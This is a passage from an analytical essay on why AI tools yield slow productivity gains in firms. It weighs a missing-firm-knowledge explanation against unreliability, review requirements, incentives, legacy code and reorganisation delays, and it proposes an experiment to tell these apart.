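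Later models did much better on the same projects, which is evidence against the stall version for this kind of work. As with ARC-AGI-3, this improvement is not enough to distinguish the delay version from the rate version, because the newer models may have practised similar work. The test also leaves out jobs that a client could never give to an outsider, where local knowledge should matter most.

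### Other reasons for slow results

A company may gain little from AI that has the necessary knowledge but is unreliable. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting its work. Even if AI is right 19 times out of 20, someone may have to check all 20 answers to find the wrong one. But unreliability is hard to separate from missing knowledge, because a bad suggestion looks the same whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use one it had.

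Legal responsibility may also require a person to approve AI's work, however good it is. This does not seem to have been a major obstacle at the company that He and colleagues studied, where nearly a third of pull requests had no human review by the end. Mistakes have worse consequences for a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer, so the software studies are a poor guide to what would happen there.

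Incentives can distort the figures in either direction. Workers who expect AI to replace them may withhold what they know, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Engineers who have to double their number of pull requests may inflate the figures by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues checked for splitting and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so it doesn't explain the increase in the number of pull requests.

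Reluctance to buy AI can't explain why it helped less with old code at that company, because the developers had the same management and the same unlimited access to AI whether they worked on old code or new. They may have been more careful with the older code because customers depended on it. But old software is often hard to change because nobody recorded why it works the way it does. In that case, the difficulty is an example of the bottleneck rather than an alternative explanation.

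The time firms take to reorganise raises the same problem. He and colleagues note that computers raised productivity between the 1970s and 1990s only where firms also changed how people worked. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) attributes firms' productivity gains from AI to lasting knowledge about the firm, which people build up by doing the work. The hypothesis predicts delays while firms find out which facts AI needs and how to supply them. Delays from renegotiating contracts and moving staff have little to do with what AI knows.

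A company could distinguish between some of these explanations with an experiment. It could choose half of its old projects at random, have experienced developers write down everything they know about them, and give the notes to AI. If AI then did much better on those projects than on the rest, missing knowledge was a large part of the problem, and written notes can supply it. If it did no better, the cause might be unreliability, the old programming language, or knowledge that the developers couldn't put into words.

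The software company Atlassian has published weaker evidence on the same point. It surveyed 1,002 US office workers in 2026 and reports that AI that understands a person's work produces up to 48% more results that the person can use without changes. But the workers themselves judged both how well AI understood their work and how usable its results were, and people with simpler jobs may rate AI higher on both. Atlassian also sells software that stores companies' internal knowledge, so it benefits if customers believe their AI lacks this knowledge.
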